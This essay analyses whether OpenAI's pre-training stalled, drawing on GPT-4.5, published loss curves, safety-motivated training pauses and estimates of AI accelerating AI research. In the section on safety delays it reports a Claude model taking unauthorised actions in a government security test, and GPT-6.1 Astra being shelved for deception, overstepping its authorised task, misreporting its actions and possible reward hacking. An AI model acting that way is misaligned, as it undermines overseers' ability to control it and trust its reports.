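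Developers had also tried training larger models first. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was probably meant to be GPT-5, as the reports about Orion also say, and that its final run lasted from about May to September 2024. OpenAI released its first reasoning model that September, so it had committed to the large run before it could see how reasoning models would do on the market. Anthropic trained Claude 3.5 Opus and Meta trained Behemoth, but neither released its model. The three companies are unlikely to have paid for these runs if they had already decided that large models were a poor investment.

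The most direct evidence of difficulty is a single sentence by Kourabi and Patel, who wrote in January 2026 that OpenAI had "now fixed their pretraining problems". This implies that OpenAI had had such problems, though Kourabi and Patel don't say what they were. They also say that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google had made significant gains by scaling up pre-training. If so, the returns to pre-training were not poor everywhere, and OpenAI's long reliance on one base model needs an explanation specific to OpenAI.

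xAI's results show that chips alone were not enough. Transformer reports that Grok 4's pre-training was the largest to date, yet reviewers didn't find the model markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, thought xAI had tried to "brute force" its way to a result without the better algorithms its competitors had developed. That would make a good recipe the scarce ingredient, and finding one takes the same experiments that a giant run crowds out.

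### Was GPT-4.5 on trend?

If pre-training had stopped working at this scale, GPT-4.5 should have scored lower than its compute would predict. tmychow tested this using eight text-only Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, that Meta released within eight months. Because the releases were so close together, tmychow assumed that Meta's methods had barely changed and that differences in the models' scores mostly reflected compute. tmychow fitted a trend between pre-training compute and benchmark scores, then extended it to GPT-4.5, which used about ten times GPT-4's compute. GPT-4.5 scored on or above the trend.

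A second method gave very similar results. It starts from GPT-4's scores and adds the gain that the Llama trend predicts for the increase in effective compute. If algorithms became four times as efficient each year, two years of progress and ten times the compute would increase effective compute 160-fold.

This is useful evidence against the idea that the GPT-4.5 run had failed, but it has several weaknesses:

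- The estimate for GPT-4 is about 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, so GPT-4.5 used about 2.5 × 10²⁶. The largest Llama 3 model used about 3.8 × 10²⁵, so the trend has to hold for nearly seven times more compute than any model used to fit it.
- The eight models come in only five sizes, and some of those that share a size differ mainly in their post-training.
- Post-training had improved between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, and may have targeted the benchmarks more closely. As a reader of the essay pointed out, it is hard to separate this from the effect of pre-training without access to the base models.
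- The trend is Meta's. If OpenAI's recipe was better than Meta's, its models should score above Meta's line, and a model that only just reached the line would be a disappointment by OpenAI's standards.

Toby Ord has replied to such arguments by agreeing that the scaling law may well be intact. But he claims that pre-training has brought much less practical benefit since GPT-4 than people in the industry expected, and no longer determines who has the best model. He thinks this has two causes. First, pre-training compute for leading models used to grow more than tenfold a year and now grows less than threefold. Second, each tenfold increase seems to help less than before, perhaps because developers had already trained on all the books and had only things like Reddit comments left to add. He estimates that together these have roughly halved pre-training's contribution to AI progress. He also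 partly attributes the stall in pre-training to the cost of running large models, which a defender of scaling would call an outside obstacle, not evidence about pre-training itself.

Ord and tmychow can both be right, because the trend can hold even when the return from extra compute is weak. Some of the disappointment arose because a model trained with ten times GPT-4's compute is only half the usual step between GPT generations on a logarithmic scale, and because users were comparing it with GPT-4 models that had been improved over two years. Benchmark scores are a poor measure of usefulness, so the Llama comparison can't settle Ord's claim that each tenfold increase in compute is now worth less in practice.

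### How difficulty turns into a choice

The two explanations are hard to separate because technical difficulty makes a project more expensive. Suppose a large run costs $450 million, takes four months, and has a 50% chance of failing so badly that the developer must start again. On average, the developer will need two attempts, which will cost $900 million and take eight months. A manager who can instead train a smaller model and spend a few million dollars on RL will do that, and can truthfully call it a business decision. But engineering good enough to prevent such failures would have halved the expected cost of the large run, and might have changed the manager's decision.

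Focusing on RL also slows progress in pre-training. When RL offers easy gains, a company moves its best engineers and spare chips to it, and problems in pre-training take longer to fix. To an outsider, the company then looks bad at pre-training, partly because it is putting less effort into it.

A return to larger pre-training runs wouldn't show which explanation was right. OpenAI would return to them if it had chosen to wait until the easy gains from RL ran out and its new data centres opened, but also if it had failed and then fixed its bugs. Comparisons between companies are more helpful. All the leading developers could use the same RL methods for easy gains, and all were short of chips, but according to SemiAnalysis, Google still improved its base models a good deal in 2025 and OpenAI didn't. If not scaling were purely a choice, I would expect the companies' results to be more alike,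 although Google has its own chips and may have had more compute to spare.

The evidence is consistent with OpenAI having chosen not to scale up pre-training for GPT-5, though earlier difficulties had narrowed its options. It had a larger base model but decided not to build on it, partly because it didn't yet know how to do so in time. OpenAI's own loss measurements, covered in the next section, are better evidence of how far its pre-training had fallen behind.

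### Delays made for safety

By 2026, developers were also delaying training runs on purpose. On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January 2027. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights (its parameters) from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision.

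*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) also reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff from pre-training, RL and inference to safety and security work. Smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei expects it to make up some, but far from all, of the lost time. He said Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

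One commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pre-training some models and planned to spend the time on post-training anyway. Outsiders can't rule this out, but if it's true, the pause would be a normal interval between runs. Either way, it isn't evidence that Anthropic had trouble with scaling. Later plots of Anthropic's progress by date should account for the pause.

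Other pauses that year followed incidents. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, after events that included a Claude model taking unauthorised actions during a British government security test. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused RL on its latest models for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned RL run. The company wanted stronger evidence of alignment first and had to isolate the systems in which models run code.

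OpenAI's pause had a safety motive, but much of the delay was engineering work. The company said the new security standards had taken substantial work and slowed its research. Some of the overhead is permanent, because monitoring takes about 20% as much compute as the inference it covers. If 50,000 GPUs are generating rollouts, monitoring them takes the equivalent of another 10,000. More capable models need stricter containment, so this overhead may well grow even if nothing in the training run breaks.

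GPT-6.1 Astra is a mixed case. OpenAI planned to release it in October 2026 but confirmed in late September that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than GPT-6 Astra in two evaluations, one testing whether it stayed within its authorised task and the other whether it reported its actions accurately.

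Nothing suggests that GPT-6.1 Astra's training run broke down or that the model lacked ability. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) says that people expected a major improvement, especially on tasks the model would do without human help. The cancellation therefore shouldn't count as a pre-training failure. But OpenAI set out to train a model it could release and got one that was more deceptive than the last. Reward hacking during RL can teach a model this sort of behaviour. OpenAI hasn't said whether that happened here, but if it did, the cancellation belongs with the difficulties of scaling RL.

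## What do the developers' own loss measurements show?

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5. Developers rarely share such figures. They are direct evidence of whether OpenAI's pre-training stalled, because they exclude gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI tested the base models on a fixed set of text from its own code that was held out of training, the same kind of text it had used to check its forecast of GPT-4's loss.

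Pachocki hopes companies will use loss to agree on shared safety standards. He wrote that OpenAI had hesitated to publish because competitors can tell from the figures where it stands. OpenAI published at a favourable time, though, since a company whose loss was still flat would have had less reason to publish.

### From GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Undoing the logarithm, the model's uncertainty about the next token fell from the equivalent of 2.7 equally likely choices to 2.5 and then 2.1. These numbers are low because code is full of brackets and repeated names that are easy to predict.

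A fall in loss of 0.15 per token adds up to 15 over a passage of 100 tokens, so the model with a loss of 0.76 assigns the correct passage about three million (e¹⁵) times the probability that GPT-4 did.

Most of the fall in loss since GPT-4 came in 2026. On thezvi's reading of the chart, GPT-5.2 was hardly better than GPT-4, improvement resumed with GPT-5.3, and GPT-6.2 was far better than GPT-5.2. An unreleased internal model is even better than GPT-6.2.

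Cotra and Denain, writing for the AI evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to the loss measurements, and the lines meet in February 2026. The loss falls by 0.022 a year on the earlier line and by 0.156 a year on the later one, 7.1 times as fast. Getting from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier pace and about one year at the later pace. With so few models, the ratio depends a good deal on how one draws the lines. A Swedish news article, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), reports that METR now puts the ratio between four and ten.

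Even a fall in loss of 0.022 a year probably overstates OpenAI's progress after GPT-4. That rate gives a total fall of 0.07 to 0.09 from 2022 to February 2026, and the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone lowered loss by about 0.08, roughly the whole fall.

However, several points on the flat line may measure much the same pre-training run, since SemiAnalysis says that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used the GPT-4o base model. The line therefore doesn't show that OpenAI spent three years failing to improve. GPT-4.5 is also an exception, because in February 2025 it had already reached about the level that GPT-5.5 reached 14 months later. So the first part of the 2026 drop brought OpenAI's main products level with a model it had probably finished training in 2024. Only the models after GPT-5.5 clearly went beyond what OpenAI had done before.

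### Why did the loss begin to fall faster?

The main explanations predict different things:

| Explanation | What the loss should do next | What a plot against training compute should show |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI fixed its problems and released stored-up research | Fall quickly for a while, then slow down | Some models from 2024–25 do worse than their compute predicts, and those of 2026 do not |
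| OpenAI got larger clusters | Keep falling while new data centres open | All the models lie close to one curve |
| Algorithms improved, partly with AI's help | Keep falling, perhaps faster, at other companies too | Each new model does better than older ones did with the same compute |
| The measurement is misleading | Show no sudden change on other kinds of text | The sudden change remains, because the test is at fault |

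OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has given the best inside evidence of accumulated research. In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, he told Kantrowitz that a coming model, code-named Spud, was a new base model with "maybe two years worth of research" in it. Over the previous 18 months, Brockman had focused mostly on GPU infrastructure and on supporting the teams that build the software for big training runs. OpenAI released Spud as GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026.

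Two years earlier, OpenAI was about to release GPT-4o. It may well have kept finding better methods while still selling models built on an old base. Those improvements would not appear in the published losses until a new base model came out, and then they would all appear at once.

But Spud can't be the whole explanation. thezvi sees the improvement starting with GPT-5.3, which came out in early February, 11 weeks before Spud. Spud brought the loss only to about GPT-4.5's level, and later models had lower losses. If there was a backlog of research, OpenAI released it over several models. Brockman was also promoting a product, although SemiAnalysis's July note that OpenAI had overcome its pre-training issues supports his account.

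In the 2020 scaling-law paper, the whole loss fell with the 0.05 power of compute. At that rate, cutting the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 through larger clusters alone would take (0.91/0.76)²⁰, or about 37, times GPT-4's compute. With an exponent of 0.10, it would take about six times. The exponent for OpenAI's code could be different again, so these figures are only a rough guide.

Even a 37-fold increase would not be remarkable over three and a half years. By one estimate mentioned earlier, better algorithms have the same effect as tripling compute each year. At that rate, algorithms alone would provide the 37-fold gain in about 3.3 years. OpenAI's latest models may therefore be near, or even behind, where steady progress from GPT-4 would have taken them. The 2026 fall in loss would then look steep mainly because there had been so little progress before it.

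AI may have helped to find some of the better algorithms. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, reports METR's estimate that by October AI research at Anthropic was progressing twice as fast as before, probably mainly because of AI. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. Anthropic did not let METR publish its own assessment of its progress on fundamental algorithms, which would have been the most useful information for interpreting the loss.

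If research at OpenAI had also doubled in pace, we might expect its loss to fall by 0.044 a year instead of 0.022. Even a tripling would give only 0.066, less than half the 0.156 that METR measured. A flagship model also takes months to train and prepare for release, so OpenAI probably did much of the work behind its early 2026 models in 2025, when AI could contribute less. Pachocki thinks an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pre-training could come as soon as 2027, which suggests that he doesn't think it has happened yet. AI assistance is more likely to explain part of the later progress than the sudden change in February.

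The next few models should help distinguish these explanations. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Getting there from 0.76 would take five or six months at the 2026 pace and about three years at the earlier pace. If the fall came mainly from a backlog, progress should eventually slow as the backlog runs out. Judging by the internal model, this had not happened by November. METR left that model out of its fit, which is sensible because an unreleased model's date isn't comparable with a release date.

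### Could the curve be misleading?

Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve comes from the way the company measured it. thezvi doubts this but considers it possible.

OpenAI's figures may not correct for a change in tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The tokenizer introduced with GPT-4o has a larger vocabulary, so it tends to split the same text into fewer, longer tokens, which are harder to predict. Suppose a file is 300 tokens long for GPT-4, with an average loss of 0.91 per token and a total of 273. If a later model predicts the file equally well but the new tokenizer splits it into 285 tokens, the average loss is 273/285, or 0.96, which makes the later model look worse than GPT-4.

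This could have hidden some real progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. It can't easily explain the drop in 2026, though, unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again to one that split the code into more tokens.

OpenAI also admits its test set is small. But every model is tested on the same text, so an unusually hard passage raises all the scores together. The remaining chance error is probably small. If, for example, token scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 and the set has 100,000 tokens, the error in the average is about 0.005. The real error would be larger because neighbouring tokens are related, but it would have to be many times larger to produce a fall of 0.15.

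Ord's other objection, which is harder to dismiss, is that recent models train with more focus on code, and OpenAI's test consists of code. A developer who put more code into the training text would get a lower loss on this test even if the model became no better at predicting anything else. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training text as an example of the boring work that can still improve pre-training.

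Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* offers some evidence on this point from 19 downloadable reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov measured their base models' loss on code, web text and a miscellaneous collection, using only text newer than the models' training data and correcting for their different tokenizers. Losses on the three kinds of text were strongly correlated, so loss on code was a good guide to loss in general. That makes Ord's objection less worrying, but OpenAI may have changed its mix of training text more than these models' developers did.

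### Did Anthropic's pre-training stall too?

Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Jared Kaplan, who wrote the article, is the company's chief science officer and was the first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training.

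METR then updated its analysis and, according to Techkoll, thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than OpenAI's. This is partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was relatively flat. The two companies used different test data, so we can compare the shapes of the curves but not their levels.

This is good evidence that the stall was mainly at OpenAI. If the whole field had run out of useful text, or scaling laws had stopped working after GPT-4, Anthropic's curve should have flattened too. SemiAnalysis's report that Google made large gains in pre-training in 2025 also supports this, but Google had not published its losses when thezvi called on it to do so in late November.

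The loss curves are better evidence about failed runs than about weak returns, though. Anthropic's loss was still falling when the company decided not to release Claude 3.5 Opus.

The faster fall that both OpenAI and Anthropic seem to show in 2026 needs a common cause, such as newer chips or more help from AI. Measurement error alone is also a less likely explanation, because Anthropic used different data. The simplest reading is that OpenAI caught up after its own stall while progress also sped up somewhat elsewhere.

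Kaplan also writes that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, and that public estimates have typically been too high. The 10²⁶ figure is about four times the estimate for GPT-4 and less than half the estimate for GPT-4.5. With the 0.05 exponent, four times the compute would lower the loss by only about 7%. Kaplan credits better algorithms with most of the recent growth in models' abilities but still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

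These figures are far below what optimists expected in 2023. At the price per operation implied by Epoch AI's cost estimate for GPT-4.5, a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost up to about $200 million. Amodei had expected models costing several billion dollars by 2025. Kaplan's "most" allows for a few much larger models, and the cost of one training run doesn't include the experiments behind it. But Anthropic evidently reached the frontier in 2026 without the enormous runs many people had thought necessary.

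### Why did capability scores show no sudden change?

Epoch AI combines many tests into a capabilities index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The best score has risen steadily by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If pre-training improved so quickly in 2026, one might have expected finished models to improve faster too.

OpenAI's models show much the same pattern. Their score rose by 17.5 points in the 15 months from o1-preview to GPT-5.2, or 14 points a year, while the loss hardly moved. The score rose by 7.8 points in the seven months from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 Sol, or between 13 and 14 points a year, after the loss had begun to fall quickly. METR's separate capability index doesn't show a change in early 2026 either.

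The reason is that ability can rise a long way with almost no change in loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, whose losses were roughly equal although o3 was much more capable. OpenAI's chart contains other such pairs, and the scores below come from Epoch AI's list:

| Models with similar loss | Earlier score | Later score | Gain |
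|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) and o3 (April 2025) | 128.8 | 147.1 | 18.3 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) and GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 126.2 | 153.3 | 27.1 |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 137.6 | 158.7 | 21.0 |

Kaplan reports that at Anthropic, too, large-scale RL greatly increased ability but hardly changed the loss. This is partly true by definition, since loss is measured on the base model before RL begins, and writing out a chain of thought doesn't lower it.

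We can also roughly estimate how much a better base model adds. GPT-4.5 scored 8.8 points more than GPT-4o, another non-reasoning model, and GPT-5.5 scored 5.4 points more than GPT-5.2, another reasoning model. The improvement in loss was similar in each case, if thezvi has read the chart correctly, and better post-training probably contributed to both gains. So this improvement in loss was worth perhaps five to nine points, which is useful but much less than the gains in the table. At the usual rate of 14 points a year, scores would have risen about five points anyway in the four months between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5.

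Three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, proposed an explanation in a note on 5 December. They think models differ in how well their base models predict text and in how well they use additional output tokens, such as those in a long chain of thought. Both capability indexes let models use output tokens flexibly, so a model can score higher by improving in either respect. OpenAI's models have relied on these two abilities to different degrees over time. METR describes the note as less thoroughly reviewed than its research reports.

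The idea fits the pairs in the table. But for total progress to stay steady in 2026, gains from using more tokens must have slowed at about the time gains from pre-training picked up. In late 2025 Ord argued that RL compute was catching up with pre-training compute, and that further increases in RL compute would become expensive once it did. If he was right, OpenAI would have had less to gain from RL and more reason to return to pre-training, which would explain the timing. Nobody has published the RL compute figures needed to check this.

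In Ivanov's study of open models, about half of the progress seems to have come from something other than lower loss. Among models with the same perplexity, the index score rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% (likely range 35% to 75%) of the 13.3-point yearly rise in the best open reasoning models. Ivanov isn't sure that this holds for the leading companies' private models.

Anthropic's scores also began rising faster at a different time from OpenAI's. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025, according to a comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that the blogger nostalgebraist began in 2024. nostalgebraist suggests that large-scale RL caused both changes and that Anthropic adopted it later.

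If so, the two companies made similar advances in a different order. OpenAI gained from RL first and improved its base models later, while Anthropic kept improving its base models and gained from large-scale RL later. By July 2026 their scores were almost the same, at 161.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 161.6 for Claude Opus 5. Neither company's flat period, in loss or in ability, reflected a field-wide limit.

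OpenAI's models may also have started improving slightly faster in 2026, with the index too imprecise to show it. If the pace had risen from 14 to 20 points a year in February, scores by July would have been only about 2.5 points higher. Epoch AI's 90% range for GPT-5.6 Sol is wider than that, running from 158.7 to 164.4.

### What is missing without training compute?

Both companies plotted loss against time, and Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart with training compute on the horizontal axis instead. Without compute on that axis, a lower loss could mean that the developer used more chips, as the ordinary scaling law describes, or that it found a better method or stopped making mistakes, which the law doesn't cover.

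GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5, for example, have similar losses. OpenAI may have built GPT-5.5 at about the same size as GPT-4.5, with much the same methods, and by 2026 been able to afford to run RL on it and sell it. Or it may have used the two years of research that Brockman described to reach GPT-4.5's loss with a much smaller and cheaper model. That would be a large advance in pre-training, but the chart would not show it.

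Release dates can also distort the apparent pace of improvement. Suppose a company finishes two base models nine months apart, and the later one has a loss 0.06 lower, which is a fall of 0.08 a year. If the company delays the earlier model's release so that the two come out only three months apart, the chart shows a fall of 0.24 a year. OpenAI probably finished training GPT-4.5 about five months before releasing it, and the delay may have been longer or shorter for other models.

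Outsiders could identify a failed run only if OpenAI published both its compute figures and the loss it had predicted for each model, including the runs it abandoned.

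## Should engineering difficulties be expected to grow with scale?

OpenAI's pre-training loss began to fall quickly in 2026, so whatever had slowed its progress wasn't permanent. But the next large increase in compute could bring a similar delay. Some people expect each step up in scale to be harder than the last, while others think developers have to solve most of these problems only once.

### The argument that they grow

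The case for growing difficulty rests on four claims:

1. Larger runs meet more faults, including rare ones that smaller runs never hit.
2. Full-scale experiments become fewer and more expensive, so developers get fewer chances to learn.
3. Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the one before.
4. Text, training tasks and other inputs run short.

If all four hold, each tenfold step takes more work than the last and brings a smaller benefit.

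More chips do mean more faults, since failure rates add up across chips. But if chips get 1.4 times faster each year, they are about twice as fast after two years, and a run with ten times the compute needs only about five times as many chips to finish in the same time. Software can also handle most failures of familiar kinds. Rare bugs are worse, because an engineer has to diagnose each new one. Nobody has published a count of these bugs for successive generations of models, so outsiders can't tell how quickly their number grows.

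The number of full-scale experiments a developer can run is its research compute divided by the compute each experiment takes. If the largest run grows tenfold and research compute grows sixfold, the developer can run 40% fewer. If both grow tenfold, the number stays the same, but each failure uses ten times as much compute. Time is a firmer limit, because a flagship run takes months whatever the budget, so a team can learn from only a few each year. Engineers do have some experience to draw on. After tenfold growth, the last generation's flagship run is the same size as a trial run at a tenth of this generation's full scale. Its lessons carry over less well for methods whose benefit depends on scale.

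The claim about loss follows directly from the scaling law. Diminishing returns reduce the gains from each run but don't make it harder to carry out. They matter because managers are less willing to pay for smaller gains.

According to Weights & Biases, the GPT-4.5 team thinks of pre-training as compression, where a model that predicts unseen text better has found more of the structure behind it. On this view, even a small fall in loss can change a model's behaviour a great deal, which is consistent with the mathematical results that began at a loss of about 0.76.

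Nobody knows how much reducible loss is left, either. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) notes that Pachocki lists the unknown floor among the problems with using loss as a limit on development. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test would remove 38% of the reducible loss if the floor were 0.60, but only 13% if it were 0.30.

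The claim about inputs has the best support. Two more tenfold increases in scale could use up the public stock of human-written text. Developers would then have to do more engineering work to filter, reword and repeat the text they have. Reinforcement learning also adds engineering work because it needs ever harder tasks. But developers can also get more from the same inputs. Anthropic reached the frontier in 2026 with models most of which were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. At Hoffmann's ratio, 10²⁶ operations would require about 18 trillion tokens, a small part of the stock.

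### The argument that they are temporary

The opposing case also has four parts:

1. A problem that engineers have solved stays solved.
2. New hardware fails often at first, then matures.
3. Budgets and staff grow.
4. AI systems now do part of the engineering.

If these hold, developers' capacity to do the work can keep up with the work itself.

Repeating an old run becomes much easier, as OpenAI's estimate that 5 to 10 people could retrain GPT-4 suggests. But a solution often works only for a particular design. For example, QK-norm stopped Marin's loss spikes but didn't suit Kimi K2, and DeepSeek trained V3 smoothly but had recurring spikes with V4. A developer that never changed its recipe could keep using its old solutions, but would miss the better algorithms that Kaplan credits with most of the recent progress.

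Some of the difficulty blamed on scale may come from new designs. The two are hard to separate because a flagship run is usually both a company's largest yet and its first with a new design. Among large open models, though, compute predicted stability poorly, which suggests that size isn't the main cause.

Hardware problems follow a similar pattern. Failures became much rarer during the GPT-4.5 run, but the next generation of chips brings new faults, and DeepSeek's reported trouble with Huawei's chips shows how much experience a developer can lose by changing supplier. If a company buys new chips for every tenfold increase in scale, it will face immature hardware each time, and failures will rise and fall with each generation, with no clear long-term trend.

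Growth in staff is now a weaker reason to expect engineering difficulties to be temporary. GPT-4.5 already took almost all of OpenAI's effort, so the company couldn't move ten times as many people to the next run. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, expected growth in both training compute and human labour to slow. If they are right, the argument that the difficulties are temporary depends increasingly on AI doing the engineering work.

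It's also possible that difficulty neither grows nor goes away, as Ryan Greenblatt's argument about constant losses to mistakes implies. Progress in 2025 fits this fairly well. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that getting large runs to work, along with much more RL, could make that year's progress very fast. In August, he found no very large jumps in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025). He measured progress by METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. It was doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with about 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically.

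### A simple accounting model

Both sides are making claims about two growth rates. Let g be the factor by which the engineering work grows from one tenfold step to the next, and h the factor by which a developer's capacity to do that work grows. Then

time for the next step = time for the last step × g/h

GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 were roughly one tenfold step and two years apart, so 24 months is a reasonable starting point. Suppose the work doubles with each step:

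| Growth in work (g) | Growth in capacity (h) | First step | Second step | Third step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 24 months | 32 months | 43 months |
| 2 | 3 | 24 months | 16 months | 11 months |

The second and third steps together take more than six years in the first case and just over two in the second. The work grows at the same rate in both cases, so someone can believe that scaling gets harder with each step and still expect it to speed up.

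Taken literally, the second case is absurd. Each step takes two-thirds as long as the one before, so a developer would complete infinitely many steps in the four years after the first. This happens because h measures growth per step, while companies hire people and buy computers by the year. If a step takes longer, capacity has more time to grow before the next one. If capacity grows by a factor of 1.5 every 24 months, the time per step settles at 24 × ln 2/ln 1.5, or about 41 months. If it grows by a factor of 3, the time settles at about 15 months. Steady growth in the work per step and in capacity leads to a steady pace. Scaling would slow to a halt only if g kept rising or capacity stopped growing. It would keep speeding up only if the growth rate of capacity kept rising, which is why AI's part in the engineering matters so much.

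The model helps organise the dispute but doesn't settle it. Nobody has measured g, because no company has published how many hours of work went into two successive flagship runs. The model also assumes that all engineering work is interchangeable, but finding a bug like the one in torch.sum may depend on one person reading the right piece of code.

g/h can't be inferred from dates alone either. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that nobody would complete a new pre-training run of 10²⁷ operations until 2027. That is four times GPT-4.5's compute, or 60% of a tenfold step on a logarithmic scale. GPT-4.5's final run probably ended around September 2024, so even if the larger run finished in January 2027, the pace would be nearly four years per tenfold step. That pace resembles the slow case in the table, but the estimate was based mainly on a shortage of chips and the need to release models quickly,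 neither of which belongs in g.

### How much of the work does AI do?

The best evidence about h comes from Anthropic. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says they held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

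*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident the acceleration isn't explained by faster growth in training compute. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thinks other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. That is plausible, because the earlier acceleration that Epoch AI measured came with the first reasoning models, without much help from AI.

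The estimate warrants caution. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Most of the evidence concerns well-defined tasks. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

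Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from speeding up further. (Mowshowitz is the blogger thezvi, and RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better ones.) However, Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks. The finding is also weak evidence about how hard a run ten times larger would be, because most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than half the compute of GPT-4.5. The company was mainly improving its methods at a scale the industry had already reached.

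### From faster progress to faster researchers

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates in three steps how much AI must be helping researchers if overall progress has doubled. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the Anthropic study.

Progress comes from larger training runs and better algorithms. If only the algorithms speed up, they have to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace of progress. Cotra estimates that they would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. The multiple is three if algorithms normally provide half of the progress.

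Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so output grows with the square root of each. Tripling output with the same compute for experiments therefore takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it, Cotra estimates a labour multiplier of four to nine.

The easy ideas go first, so each further improvement takes more work. After several months of faster progress, researchers need more help to maintain the pace, and Cotra guesses that they now need a speed-up of about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report that the company's internal models speed them up about 12 times. Cotra compares such a speed-up to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside, which Anthropic probably couldn't have achieved no matter how many people it hired.

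The result is very sensitive to METR's estimate. If algorithms normally provide half of the progress and AI causes all of the acceleration, the first two steps give:

| Overall pace of progress | Required pace of algorithmic progress | Required labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

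METR wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3. So AI may be multiplying researchers' labour by anywhere from less than three to more than twenty. The staff's own figure only weakly supports the middle of that range, since people are poor judges of how much faster a tool makes them.

Cotra's model also shows how AI could produce an h of about 3. With a fixed amount of compute for experiments, multiplying labour by ten multiplies output by √10, or about 3.2. But h measures growth during a single step, so if AI multiplied labour by ten during one step and then stopped improving, capacity would return to its old growth rate. To get the same h again, AI would have to multiply labour a hundredfold by the end of the next step.

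A direct measure of AI's share of the work suggests a more modest speed-up. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies report how much of their AI research and development is done by AI. The company estimated, partly from Claude's own ratings, that Claude had led 26% of this work in August under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. If AI did 26% of a job instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole job would go only 1.35 times as fast. A tenfold speed-up would require AI to remove 90% of the time people spend. The two estimates don't contradict each other, because AI also helps with work that people lead, but the parts that AI can't yet do still limit the overall speed-up.

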